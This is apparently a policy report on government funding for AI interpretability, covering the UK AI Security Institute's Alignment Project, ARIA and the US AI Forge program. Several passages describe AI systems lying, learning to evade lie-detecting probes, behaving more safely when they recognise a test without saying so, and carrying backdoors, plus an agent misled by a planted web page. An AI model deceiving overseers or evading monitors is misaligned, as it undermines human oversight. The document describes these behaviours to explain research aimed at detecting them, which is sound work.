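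A further shift may follow from rules the administration proposed that would give political appointees control over research grants. In September 2026, the House passed a temporary spending bill that pauses those rules, as Kovac reported in *House passes stopgap bill that pauses changes to federal science grant-making process*. Researchers who propose unfashionable interpretability projects have more to lose from such rules than contractors who answer an agency's call, because those researchers depend on other scientists to recognize the value of their projects.

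For fiscal 2027, the administration requested a 54% cut to NSF, and House appropriators backed a 20% cut. Senate appropriators proposed a small increase, to $8.8 billion, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. Current funding runs out on December 11, 2026 (McKenzie, 2026, *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*). The outcome could directly affect NDIF. By August 2025, NSF had committed $6,191,643 of the $9 million it announced for NDIF, and fiscal 2027 is the last full budget year before the award ends.

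## 2024 to 2026: Grants from the UK AI Security Institute and allied funders

The UK government set up the AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. Since 2024, AISI has launched three grant schemes for outside researchers. Applicants choose their own projects, as they do at NSF, but AISI's researchers publish lists of problems they want solved and, in two of the schemes, help shortlisted applicants revise their plans. AISI's researchers therefore have more influence over the funded research than NSF's program officers usually have.

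### Which grants could pay for interpretability

In May 2024, at an international summit in Seoul, AISI announced the Systemic Safety Grants for research on the risks that arise as hospitals, banks, transport networks and other institutions come to depend on AI. According to AISI's *Strengthening AI Resilience*, more than 300 teams applied. Over 150 outside reviewers shortlisted 82 applications, an expert panel judged the shortlist on merit and potential impact, and AISI chose 20. Each winner received a seed grant of up to £200,000.

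None of the 20 project titles mentions interpretability or explanation, because the call was about how AI affects the institutions around it. The winners proposed to study subjects including disinformation during security incidents, the use of AI in judges' decisions, and the privacy risks of smart wearable devices. A team that wanted to trace computations inside a network would have struggled to show how its work would benefit an institution such as a hospital.

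The Challenge Fund offers grants of up to £200,000 for work on four security challenges. AISI wants to reduce risks such as attacks on AI systems and attempts to bypass their safeguards, but it also welcomes other topics related to safe and secure AI. Interpretability research could therefore qualify, and would probably have the best chance if it directly protected a model. For example, a team might try to use a model's internal activations to detect when a user is tricking the model into ignoring its rules.

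The Alignment Project, launched on July 30, 2025, lists interpretability as a separate research area. Alignment research aims to build AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and remains under human oversight. To be in scope, a project must help prevent dangerous behavior by AI systems.

### The Alignment Project's terms

Grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million, and the funders may consider larger ones. Researchers can also apply for computing time, and Amazon Web Services provided £5 million in cloud credits for this, according to Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025). AISI assigns each team an expert, usually for monthly calls. Companies can receive venture capital instead of a grant, in which case private investors take a stake in the business.

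The first application allows up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on deliverables and timing, and 200 on the budget. AISI told applicants in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) that a proposal had to pass all five of its screening criteria. The institute had no preference between theory and experiment or between large teams and single researchers.

Two of the criteria, innovation and practical use, can conflict for interpretability projects. To count as innovative, a project must go beyond incremental improvements, much as DARPA required in 2016. It must also produce clear, tangible outputs to count as practical, and AISI checks at the end whether the team achieved the agreed outcomes. But a researcher who looks for a mechanism inside a model may find that it does not exist. AISI accepts papers, code and experiments as deliverables, so a team could protect itself by promising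 a careful search rather than a particular discovery.

The recommended length was 4 to 6 months for projects AISI funded directly and 6 to 24 months for the rest. Even the upper limit was shorter than DARPA's four years or the ERC's five. AISI was flexible about length, however, and its parent department, DSIT, funded at least one two-year project.

AISI did not rule out any method or topic within interpretability. Its published exclusions concern costs, such as lobbying, staff training, and equipment mainly for use after the project ends. But proposals had to be relevant to dangerous behavior by AI systems, so an applicant who wanted to make loan refusals easier to understand would have had to explain the connection.

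### Four problems for interpretability researchers

AISI's research agenda lists fields from the most theoretical, such as cryptography and complexity theory, to the most empirical. Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project*, a funding digest, places interpretability eighth, between cognitive science and benchmark design. AISI's *Our priority research areas* explains that some areas have more detail because staff had already worked on them, not because they are more important. Applicants could also propose projects outside the list.

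AISI's *Interpretability* names four problems. One is how to tell when an AI system is lying. AISI refers applicants to research on linear probes, which work as follows:

1. Have a model answer many questions, some honestly and some deceptively. Each time, record the internal values h₁ to hₙ in one layer.
2. Fit a weight w for each value and a constant b, so that p = 1/(1 + e^−(w₁h₁ + … + wₙhₙ + b)) is close to 1 for the lies and close to 0 for the honest answers.
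3. Calculate p for new answers and flag those with high values. If the sum in the exponent is 2, for example, p is 0.88.

AISI's questions are mostly about how such a detector could fail. Suppose a user believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, while the model correctly represents the capital as Canberra. A probe meant to detect what the model represents as true might instead detect its representation of the user's belief. Researchers would notice this error only if they tested the probe on conversations where the two differ.

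Training can also defeat a detector. If developers penalize a model whenever the probe flags a lie, the model may become honest or learn to lie without triggering the probe. AISI points out that this could happen by accident if the detector's results leak into later training. It also wants to know whether detectors developed on weak models work on stronger ones, and whether combining probes with persistent questioning would catch more lies.

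Another problem is that current methods of interpretability may not work on future models. AISI's main example is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that tries to break a model's internal values into separate concepts. It represents the values h as a combination of many units with activities a₁ to aₘ, most of them zero. Training minimizes

(error in reconstructing h)² + λ(a₁ + … + aₘ)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty on active units. The penalty makes the result easier to read, but it can also leave holes. Text about a dog could activate both an "animal" unit and a "dog" unit. If λ is 0.1 and both have an activity of 1, the penalty is 0.20. A single "dog" unit that also covers the animal part might need an activity of only 1.4, for a penalty of 0.14. The autoencoder then has a reason to leave the "animal" unit off for dogs. A researcher who used that unit to detect animals would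 miss every dog, and a "deception" unit could miss a common type of lie in the same way.

AISI wants more efficient versions of these tools and tests of whether they still help when a model's concepts are unfamiliar to people, as in superhuman chess. It also suggests that models might reason in internal numerical values instead of words. Researchers now label a unit largely by looking at the text that activates it, which would be difficult if much of the reasoning produced no text.

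The agenda also covers changing a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, while it runs. One use is to stop a model from recognizing that someone is testing it. Researchers can average the activations on prompts that look like tests and subtract the average on ordinary prompts. This gives a vector v that roughly represents test awareness. They then replace the model's activations h with h − αv, where α sets the size of the change, and repeat the test.

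Suppose a model refuses 98% of harmful requests in a normal test but only 80% after this change. The difference suggests that the normal test made the model look safer than it is. But any disturbance might make a model refuse less often, so a good experiment would also subtract random numbers of the same overall size for comparison. As an alternative, AISI suggests rewording the test until it no longer activates the model's representation of being tested, which avoids forcing the model into an unnatural internal state.

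The last problem is to use information in the model itself to find situations in which it would behave maliciously. This resembles trigger reconstruction in TrojAI, except that the behavior may have arisen without anyone planting it. AISI hopes that a solution would let developers train models on realistic examples of those situations before release. The goal is ambitious, since IARPA's evaluators later concluded that traditional trigger searches were infeasible for the largest models.

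AISI sets no numerical targets for these problems. It describes useful progress as detectors that keep working on more capable models, or interventions reliable enough to become a central safety technique. It says no intervention has reached that point yet. The agenda is much closer to mechanistic interpretability than anything DARPA requested in 2016, and it does not require an interface or a user study. But AISI still treats understanding mainly as a means to an end, so a very reliable lie detector could satisfy the agenda without explaining why the model lied.

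The agenda also draws heavily on companies' research. The three studies that AISI cites as examples of promising, resource-intensive interpretability all came from Anthropic, and it recommends research lists from Google DeepMind and Anthropic as sources of ideas. Sparse autoencoders were already popular, so if a funded team now improves them, AISI's agenda may not be the reason.

### The first 60 projects

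AISI received its 800-plus applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The 60 winners came from eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. About 7% of all applicants succeeded, compared with 59% of those shortlisted. Most applicants were therefore rejected after the short first application and never received expert help with their plans.

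The February 2026 announcement listed £27 million as the total available. AISI's *The Alignment Project* later described the same sum as the amount awarded in the first round, which would make the average grant about £450,000.

Interpretability was a small part of the work that winners and funders publicized. The table covers eight projects described by AISI; the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, Germany (2026); Amii, an AI institute in Alberta, Canada (2026); and Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*. A project counts as interpretability if its description includes plans to read or change a model's internal values.

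| Project | Institution | Subject | Counts as interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test awareness | ELLIS Institute | Models that recognize tests and behave differently in them | Yes |
| Scientist AI | LawZero | A system that proposes and checks hypotheses in readable language | No |
| Mechanism and information design | Yale and MIT | Economic theories of rules and incentives, applied to AI | No |
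| Energy Conserving Descent | Stanford | A more predictable way to train models | No |
| A Mathematical Model of Misalignment | Stanford | How training can produce a dangerous system | No |
| (Mis)aligned Preferences | Stanford | Data needed for AI agents to reflect honest human preferences | No |
| Emergent misalignment | Amii | Correcting bad behavior through continued training | No |
| Long-tail failures | Amii | Estimating the risk of very rare errors | No |

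AISI chose three of the eight projects to show the range of its awards, and the other five come from institutions that announced their own grants, so one in eight is not an estimate for all 60 projects. Under a looser rule that included any attempt to make an AI system's reasoning readable, LawZero's project would also count.

The ELLIS Institute's grant pays five researchers to work full time for two years under Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Jonas Geiping. The team has promised to release benchmarks, methods for probing models, code for steering them, and recipes for training "model organisms", which are AI models deliberately trained to have a certain problem so that researchers can study it knowing the right answer in advance. IARPA planted backdoors in models for the same reason.

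The project has already led to a paper, published in November. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) studies a model that recognizes a test without mentioning this in its written output. A monitor that only reads the text would miss the problem, so access to the model's internal values could make a real difference. The researchers trained their model on documents generated by other language models. In TrojAI, artificial training left traces that made some backdoors unusually easy to find, so a detector that works on the model organism would still need testing on models that developed test awareness by themselves.

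The grant probably did not start this line of research. AISI's interpretability agenda cites a 2025 study by Abdelnabi and a colleague three times, including for an intervention on test awareness. The research influenced the agenda before AISI funded more of it, much as papers from 2015 and 2016 had influenced DARPA's announcement. But five full-time researchers are a large addition, and without them the team would probably have done less or worked more slowly.

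LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is taking a different approach with Scientist AI, in which one component proposes a hypothesis and another checks it. The two communicate in ordinary language. The system also tracks where its information came from and how trustworthy each source is, so that it can distinguish fact from opinion. A person can read the messages between the components, and if there is no other channel, they contain everything the components pass to each other. But the messages do not show how either component reached its conclusion. Researchers could test whether the checker uses a stated reason by changing that reason and seeing whether the verdict changes.

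The Stanford training project aims to make training more predictable rather than to explain the resulting networks. Current methods produce good models, but developers cannot easily predict which of many possible solutions a network will reach. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a method that treats a network's weights as the position of a particle moving across a landscape of errors without losing energy. In theory, the time the particle spends in each region follows a known probability distribution. If the method works on large models, developers might be able to steer training toward safer solutions, even without knowing what any particular unit does.

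Another funded paper, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), studies a training stage that aims to improve a model's behavior before the final adjustments. OpenAI published a blog post about this stage in March 2026, which the paper cites. The Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) jointly funded the research. A publicly funded team and a company worked on the same subject within months of each other, so AISI's grant probably affected who did this study more than it affected the choice of subject.

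### The missing second round

In February 2026, the UK government said a second round would open that summer. AISI later wrote on the project's website, without giving a reason, that it was unlikely to run a similar program in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

The change mattered most to the roughly 41 teams that were shortlisted but not funded. AISI had told unsuccessful applicants that they could revise their proposals for future rounds, and these teams had spent weeks improving theirs with its staff. Interpretability groups often need to hire people with scarce skills, and they cannot easily ask candidates to wait for a funding call with no date. DARPA's and IARPA's programs gave researchers less choice of problem, but their contractors had a plan for several years of work.

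### ARIA and the Canadian institute

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK agency inspired by DARPA, belongs to the Alignment Project's coalition and also runs a larger program, Safeguarded AI. According to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, ARIA put £59 million into the program, which was announced in 2024.

ARIA wants quantitative guarantees of safety. For an AI system that helps run an electricity grid, researchers would build a mathematical model of the grid and define what counts as harm, such as a blackout. They would then try to prove that the AI's proposed actions keep the probability of harm below a limit, for example 1 in 10,000 per year. A separate program would check the proof before the actions take effect.

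This gives researchers a clearer target than anything in AISI's interpretability agenda. It also makes interpretability less necessary, since the checker can approve an action without anyone knowing how the network produced it. But the guarantee covers only the mathematical model. If the model omits a type of storm that brings down power lines, the grid can fail even when the proof is correct.

The Alignment Project and Safeguarded AI have overlapping aims. In statements published by AISI, two of the Alignment Project's advisers, Andrea Lincoln and Shafi Goldwasser, praised it for pursuing provable guarantees, and much of its agenda is mathematical theory. Still, the Alignment Project is a more natural fit than Safeguarded AI for a researcher who wants to study a language model's internal values.

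The Canadian AI Safety Institute's research program, run by the research organization CIFAR, funded four researchers as part of the Alignment Project. The two at Amii, Linglong Kong and Bei Jiang, each received computing resources and $165,000 (presumably Canadian) for one year, with the option of a second. These terms resemble those of a small UK AISI grant, and the applicants proposed their own methods.

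Neither Amii project is about a model's internal workings, but Jiang's shows why some researchers look for alternatives to ordinary testing. If a model passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000 by a standard statistical rule. At that rate, a system used a million times a day would fail about 3,000 times daily. Jiang plans to borrow statistical tools from other fields that deal with rare events. Interpretability researchers hope to reduce this uncertainty by finding the cause of a failure before it occurs, which would be more informative but is much harder to do reliably.

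### Company money in a public fund

OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and AWS support the Alignment Project, along with several governments, philanthropies and investors. OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the £27 million total, enough for roughly 12 average grants. Anthropic and AWS contribute computing resources, according to Transformer. AI companies are also involved in AI Forge, but in a different role.

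The main argument for accepting the money is that independent alignment research had so little funding. The publication Transformer, which is mostly funded by Open Philanthropy, estimated that Open Philanthropy, the field's largest philanthropy, spent around $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. The Alignment Project began with about $20 million. Cloud credits also address the shortage of computing power that led NSF to fund NDIF. Mia Glaese, an OpenAI vice president, argued that no single organization would solve the hardest problems and that the field needs independent teams to test different assumptions.

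In *OpenAI and Microsoft Join UK Effort to Rein In Rogue AI*, Quinn questioned how seriously the companies and the government were taking the effort, calling £27 million "a rounding error" next to the trillions going into AI development. This is a fair criticism of the companies' priorities, but a £450,000 grant can still make a large difference to a university laboratory.

Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud provider Civo, warned in Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) against depending too much on foreign technology companies, some of which compete with Civo. His warning was about control of data and infrastructure, not the usual worry about independence, which is that a company will steer public research toward its own interests.

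The project's own rules are a more direct reason for concern. They let each funder add its own criteria, so a company could favor work that helps it sell safer products over work that exposes a flaw in them. NSF said it gave Amazon no such role in their joint program. AISI also sets any limits on publication case by case, depending partly on who provides the money, and advises researchers to check before releasing results. Recipients own their inventions but must give the project a free worldwide license that it can pass on to others.

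There are personal connections too. Bengio sits on the expert advisory board and founded LawZero, one of the grant winners. Among the other advisers, Zico Kolter is on OpenAI's board and Sydney Levine works at Google DeepMind. AISI says the advisers guide the project's direction and research focus, which is a different job from choosing who gets grants. Because AI safety is a small field, a board without such connections would probably know less about it.

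AISI's published safeguards include considering conflicts of interest from the first stage of review and excluding from the final panel the staff who helped applicants with their proposals. OpenAI stated that its contribution would not influence how projects are chosen and would only increase the number of vetted teams that receive support, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*. These commitments are useful, but the conflict-of-interest rule does not specify what happens when an adviser's own organization applies, and OpenAI's promise does not apply to other funders.

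AISI also has a problem that NSF did not have with Amazon, because it tests models made by some of the companies that contribute to its fund. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of AI governance, notes that no law created the institute and that its mandate shifted twice in 15 months. When a company refuses to let AISI examine a model before release, nobody has to tell Parliament or the public. The study also reports that members of Parliament have questioned the institute's independence. None of this shows that company money affected a grant, but it increases the need for clear rules.

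The timing suggests that OpenAI had little influence over the first awards. AISI planned to tell applicants its decisions in November 2025, and the ELLIS Institute announced its grant ten days before the government announced OpenAI's pledge. But talks with OpenAI could have begun earlier, and the extra money may have increased the number of winners. A second round would have allowed a comparison between projects chosen before and after OpenAI joined.

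## 2025 to 2026: AI Forge and the return of defense-led funding

The White House released *America's AI Action Plan* on July 23, 2025, a week before the UK launched the Alignment Project. The plan recommended that DARPA lead a program to develop technology for AI interpretability, control and adversarial robustness, working with NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that tests advanced AI models.

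The administration justified the program by arguing that large language models are hard to use in defense, where lives are at stake, because engineers know in general how the models work but often cannot explain a particular output. As Breaking Defense's *How the Pentagon plays into Trump's sprawling artificial intelligence 'Action Plan'* pointed out, the plan is not an executive order, so it recommended the program without requiring it.

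Following the recommendation, the agencies held a workshop in January 2026 with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies, who agreed on a list of research problems. On June 1, NSF and DARPA published the list as a report with 15 challenges, five each for interpretability, control and adversarial robustness. Control means getting AI systems to carry out human intent reliably, and adversarial robustness means keeping them working under deliberate attack.

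Officials justify AI Forge by saying that private industry neglects these problems, but AI companies helped choose them. Companies know best what they are leaving undone, but several already pay for interpretability research, so this justification is weaker here than it would be for, say, software that handles classified data. DARPA also tells companies that by joining they can "help shape the verification infrastructure for the next generation of AI systems", and a company has an obvious interest in tests that its own products will pass. Companies' influence on AI Forge's research agenda differs from their role in Britain, where they gave money to a public fund.

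### What "operational interpretability" means

In the report, NSF and DARPA define interpretability as making the behavior, decisions and impacts of AI systems understandable to humans, a definition broad enough to include explainability. Their goal is "operational interpretability", meaning methods that people can use on real missions as well as in a laboratory. The methods should work on large systems, suit the user's job and allow someone to check the results. Researchers should test them on benchmarks that resemble military or intelligence work.

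The five interpretability challenges are mostly questions with a paragraph or two of background. None has a numerical target, so applicants have to work out for themselves what would count as success.

### Causes that predict behavior

One challenge is to turn causal interpretability from academic demonstrations into a tool for predicting what a model will do. NSF and DARPA say that many current methods show only that a feature mattered. They want to know which internal mechanisms cause a decision, how those mechanisms behave under stress, and how the model's logic shifts during use.

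Suppose a model labels ships in satellite pictures as moving or stationary, and a researcher finds a group of units that responds to wakes. When the researcher switches those units off, the model stops labeling ships in ordinary pictures as moving. This is a good causal intervention, but it only covers conditions the researcher has already seen.

A successful result would include predictions made before testing. The researcher might predict that in rough seas, where waves resemble wakes, the share of anchored ships labeled "moving" will rise from 4% to about 20%, and that holding the wake units at their usual value for anchored ships will bring it back to about 4%. If both predictions are correct, operators will know to doubt the model in rough seas, and engineers will know what to fix.

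The internal analysis should also predict errors better than a simpler method does. Someone who has never looked inside the model might guess that rough seas would cause errors. If forecasters who see only the model's past answers predict its errors correctly 80% of the time, and forecasters who also know the mechanism do so 82% of the time, the internal analysis has added little. The report does not include this comparison, and adding it would be an easy improvement.

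### Failures that develop over many steps

Another challenge concerns systems that fail only after a long series of actions. The investigator has no access to the model's internal values, as is usual with a commercial model, and has to find the root cause from its behavior. One possible method is to replay the failure:

1. Save the system's full state at regular intervals, including its memory, its files and its simulated surroundings.
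2. After a failure, restart from each saved point many times and record how often the system fails again. Many restarts are necessary because the same model can act differently each time.
3. Find the interval in which the failure rate jumps.
4. Change one suspicious event in that interval and repeat the restarts.
5. Change an unrelated event as a control.

Suppose an AI agent that manages fuel deliveries sends a truck to the wrong base at step 180, after reading a message at step 12 that gave a distance in the wrong unit. The agent fails in 5% of runs restarted from before step 12 and 40% of runs restarted from after it. If correcting the message brings the failure rate back to 5%, the error added 35 percentage points, or about seven-eighths of the failures that followed it.

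A successful method would correctly identify the causes of failures that evaluators had planted, without attributing them to events that played no part. It would also have to keep the number of runs manageable. Restarting 100 times from each of 200 steps takes 20,000 runs, though saving the state only every 20 steps would reduce the first search to about 1,000. Causes that matter only in combination take many more runs to find, since 200 steps contain 19,900 pairs.

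Real deployments are even harder to investigate because events in the outside world can't be replayed. For example, investigators can't rerun an agent's email exchange with a colleague 100 times. NSF and DARPA therefore also want tools that monitor systems continuously and keep records that investigators can verify.

### Automatic explanations with a check

Experts analyzing one model at a time cannot keep up with the number of models in use, so the organizers also want systems that automatically produce explanations suited to different users and covering text, pictures, sound and other sensor data. The organizers warn that automation could produce "fluent but unfaithful narratives" and lead people to trust a system too much. DARPA's earlier user studies left this problem mostly unresolved, and this time the funders made checking the explanations part of the task.

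The share of false explanations among those a checker accepts depends partly on how many it receives. Suppose a system writes 1,000 explanations, of which 200 are false, and a checker catches 90% of the false ones but wrongly rejects 10% of the true ones. It accepts 720 true explanations and 20 false ones, so 2.7% of the explanations that reach users are false. If 500 had been false, the same checker would have accepted 450 true explanations and 50 false ones, and 10% of those reaching users would be false.

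A team would therefore have to report how often the explainer and the checker each make mistakes, and measure again whenever the model changes. This requires cases with a known answer, such as models that researchers have deliberately given a particular behavior. The team should also show that the checker doesn't tend to make the same mistakes as the explainer, which is a risk if both are built on the same language model. It would also have to test the explanations with their intended users, since an accurate explanation written for an engineer may be useless to an analyst.

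### Tracing what an agent did

The organizers want operators to be able to follow how an agent sets goals, makes plans, uses tools and updates its memory. This requires explaining why a system took a series of actions rather than why a model produced a word.

For example, an agent that orders supplies reads a web page claiming that a certain vendor is unreliable, and saves a note about it. Three weeks later it rejects that vendor's bid, the cheapest, and cites concerns about delivery times. A useful trace would link the rejection to the note and the note to the web page. Deleting the note and rerunning the decision tests the trace. If the agent still rejects the vendor, the trace is wrong. The agent's written reason needs the same kind of test, because the agent may not have used it.

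NSF and DARPA also suggest behavioral "fingerprints" that identify common types of failure or link odd behavior to a particular training process. To test these, a team could train several agents with different known flaws and have someone else match each fingerprint to the right flaw. Showing that the fingerprints also work on an agent whose flaw nobody planted would be harder.

### Is checking AI science interpretability?

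The last interpretability challenge is to evaluate AI systems that do scientific research, including systems whose knowledge exceeds that of human experts. NSF and DARPA want ways to check code, proofs and experiments, as well as outputs that are harder to verify, such as explanations and research judgments. They also want tests of the evaluators, which may be people, AI systems or both.

Success here would mean that an evaluator's judgments later prove accurate. Suppose an AI system proposes 200 new materials, and an evaluator gives 50 of them a 90% chance of having the predicted strength. If a laboratory makes all 50 and about 45 are strong enough, the evaluator's confidence was justified. If only 25 are, it was far too high. The laboratory should also make some of the materials the evaluator rated poorly, to check whether any of them are strong enough.

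Most of this is not interpretability. The evaluator could do the job without knowing how the AI system arrived at its proposals, and a computer-checked proof is correct whatever process produced it. The part about judging explanations comes closer, but a scientific explanation is usually about the material, not the model that proposed it. The challenge on causal methods links science and interpretability better, since it mentions extracting new concepts from models trained on scientific data.

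The organizers seem to have reached a similar view. The program's second list of challenges, in GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, puts verification of scientific results under a new fourth heading, AI Assurance.

### What changed since 2016

In its 2016 announcement, DARPA aimed to help users decide when to rely on an AI system. The 2026 report has the same general purpose but a different emphasis.

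| | Explainable AI, 2016 | AI Forge, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred word | Explainable | Interpretable |
| Users | Analysts and test operators who depend on a system's decisions | Operators and others with distinct roles, including those who audit systems |
| Systems | Image and video classifiers, simulated vehicles | Large general-purpose models and agents |
| Causes | Plausible explanations acceptable | Testable claims about what caused the behavior |
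| Tests | Experiments with users, on five measures | Mission-relevant benchmarks, still unspecified |
| Required parts | An explainable model and an interface | No fixed design |

The 2026 challenges mention operators repeatedly, but unlike the 2016 announcement, they do not require an interface or tests on people. Users therefore have less influence over the work, and a team could correctly identify the cause of a failure but present it in a form that no operator could use. Oregon State's review experiment showed that the way people use an explanation can make a large difference.

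The wording on causes is clearly better in 2026, when NSF and DARPA treat plausible stories about a system's reasoning as a hazard and ask for claims that an experiment could disprove, than in 2016, when DARPA was open to such stories. The research probably came before the new wording, as it had in 2016. The 2026 report credits "promising academic research" with laying the foundations of causal interpretability, and DARPA and NSF had funded some of that research, including work by Bau's group.

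NSF and DARPA are more ambitious about testing than DARPA was in 2016, but less specific. They call for rigorous benchmarks but have not supplied any for interpretability, so each team may again have to devise its own. If so, the council that runs the program will find it as hard to compare results as DARPA did after it dropped its common test problems.

### Who can apply, and for what

Riverside Research, a nonprofit, administers the program. It sends the call for proposals to universities that have joined the AI Forge forum and passes their applications to the Governing Council. The council picks some teams to present their ideas on a Pitch Day and then chooses the winners. Riverside Research negotiates a subcontract with each winning university. The council sees a demonstration of the results at the end. NSF takes part through its technology and partnerships directorate, but its usual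 panels of outside scientists are not involved.

Each university may submit one abstract of up to five pages per cycle, on one challenge. According to GovSignals, if a university sends several, the program evaluates only the first that meets the rules. A university with one group working on interpretability and another on control therefore has to choose between them before any outside expert sees either idea. That favors well-known professors and subjects that the university's administrators can understand. Researchers can partly get around the limit by joining another university's team, which the rules allow.

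The awards last 12 months. DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), the request for information it sent to universities in June, gave a range of $750,000 to $3 million or more per project. The first cycle capped awards at $1.5 million, including overhead. That cap is within the range DARPA expected to pay each Explainable AI team per year, but those teams were to be funded for four years.

Computing costs do not count toward the cap and have no fixed limit. Applicants estimate the cloud computing or model credits they need. This support could be the program's most valuable offer to a university, since NSF's shared service has no access to leading commercial models. Replaying long failures could work on commercial models, but researchers who want to trace internal causes will still have to use open models unless the companies also provide access to their models' internal values.

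Only US citizens and permanent residents can lead or co-lead a project. In June, DARPA had expected to apply this limit to all key research staff, but the later rules allow someone on an H-1B work visa to serve as a technical lead. Every foreign participant, including permanent residents, must still submit extra forms and get approval before the pitch phase. Many AI researchers at American universities are foreign nationals, so some of the people best qualified to lead a project can work on it but not lead it.

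Teams are expected to release their results under a permissive open-source license, preferably Apache 2.0, which lets anyone, including AI companies, use and change the software for free, even in commercial products. NSF and DARPA hope that sharing early-stage research this way will speed up the use of AI by industry and federal agencies.

The organizers plan to revise the challenges every six months and invite new proposals about as often, so the list would change at least once during a year-long project.

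### No announced winners by late November

DARPA received nearly 130 responses to its request for information and took them as proof of "urgent, nationwide demand". They are weaker evidence than that, because a response was at most eight pages long and any university that might want the money had good reason to send one. DARPA used the responses to build its list of interested universities.

In late August, the program's site listed 129 participating universities, no active projects and no published results. The list included all seven universities that had led teams in the Explainable AI program, along with Purdue, which built some of the best TrojAI detectors, and Northeastern, which runs NDIF. It did not include Stanford, Princeton or Duke. According to GovSignals, the first cycle had already closed to applications.

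DARPA expects to make several awards a year. If all 129 universities submitted one abstract in each of two cycles and ten projects won in total, about 4% of the abstracts would succeed, compared with 7% of applications to the UK's Alignment Project.

As of November 25, the public site still named no winners, but it had the second list of challenges, which has nine instead of 15. Only two come under interpretability, "Predict Emerging Failure" and "Establish Causal Accountability". The overall question is now whether people can detect a developing failure early enough to act, find its cause and correct it. Automatic explanation and agent tracing no longer have their own headings. A team could still fit either into the new list, for example by tracing an agent to find out why it failed, but an explanation that helps someone understand a system working normally would be harder to justify.

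The site also uses a new name for CAISI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that in September President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". AI Forge has kept its name so far.

### A year for problems that may take ten

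The interpretability goals in the first report are very ambitious for 12-month projects. NSF and DARPA wrote that they wanted "a broadly applicable causal science of model behavior". The Federation of American Scientists memo cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that reliably understanding models' internal workings could take 5 to 10 years. An AI Forge project is also shorter than the time DARPA's 2016 plan allowed before its first formal evaluation.

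In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (December 2026) announced that Anthropic's interpretability team was shifting its focus from fully explaining neural networks, which had proved difficult, to safety work that can produce results within 18 months. The team has made more progress with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic is building some of its monitors on them. But the team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

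Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, described a similar change in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. His team now judges its work by proxy tasks, which are measurable problems on today's models that stand in for a larger safety goal.

Lindsey's post supports AI Forge's aim but casts doubt on its schedule. The program's goal of operational interpretability resembles what Anthropic's team now wants, since an operator who needs to know why an agent failed does not need a full account of the model. The two interpretability challenges on the second list are narrower in this way. But Anthropic's researchers already have staff, software and full access to their company's models, and they are still allowing 18 months for the more practical work. A university team has 12 months and may have to spend the first few hiring.

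The case for short awards is that AI changes quickly. Nobody writing a four-year plan in 2016 could have anticipated large language models, and a funder that commits only a year at a time can stop paying for methods that no longer matter. A year is also enough to build a good benchmark, or to test whether one mechanism predicts one model's errors in new conditions.

However, short deadlines may discourage risky research. DARPA describes the projects as high-risk and high-reward, but a team that has to demonstrate something to the council in 12 months will be tempted to extend a method that already works. The organizers could reduce this problem by funding successful teams for a second year without making them compete again, and by accepting well-documented failures as valid results.

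### Proposals from outside the program

Before the Action Plan came out, the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy nonprofit, had urged the government to support interpretability. In its response to the plan, it listed its earlier proposals, which included standard benchmarks, common tasks and user-centered research. AI Forge has adopted standard benchmarks as a goal, but has no equivalent of DARPA's old requirement to study users.

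In its memo on interpretability, the federation suggests funding methods beyond research contracts, including prizes, tax credits and advance market commitments, in which the government promises to buy a product that meets a stated standard if anyone develops it. Suppose an agency promised $20 million for a tool that finds the true cause of at least 90% of planted agent failures, with few false accusations. Companies and universities could try any method for as long as they liked, and the agency would pay only for success. But such a commitment would suit companies better, because a university laboratory usually cannot afford years of work without money up front.

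The memo also recommends that companies, interpretability researchers and government laboratories agree to attack AI systems together and then study the weaknesses they find. This would give researchers real failures to explain. Without these, AI Forge's teams might have to invent examples.

Finally, it proposes that agencies favor interpretable systems when they buy AI for high-stakes uses, by counting poor understanding of a system as a cost. If one system costs $10 million and a better-understood rival costs $11 million, an agency that valued the difference in risk at $2 million would buy the second. Unlike a research grant, this would give companies a commercial reason to make their models easier to understand.

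The Federation of American Scientists memo acknowledges that nobody can yet rank AI systems by how well people understand them. It suggests that NIST could develop standard measures, and mentions a proposal by Bau and other researchers for a NIST working group on interpretability and control. Without such measures, a company could win the preference with explanations that are merely convincing.

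## Fixed milestones versus researcher-chosen projects: the evidence

AI Forge gives university teams a list of problems and 12 months to show results. The European Research Council (ERC) lets a scientist choose a problem and spend up to five years on it. These programs differ in who picks the problem and in how soon the researcher must show results, and a funder can change one without the other. For example, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, mostly lets scientists choose their own subjects, but it may decline to renew a grant whose first results look weak. Economists have studied both differences, though mostly in medicine and defense.

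### What each side gets right

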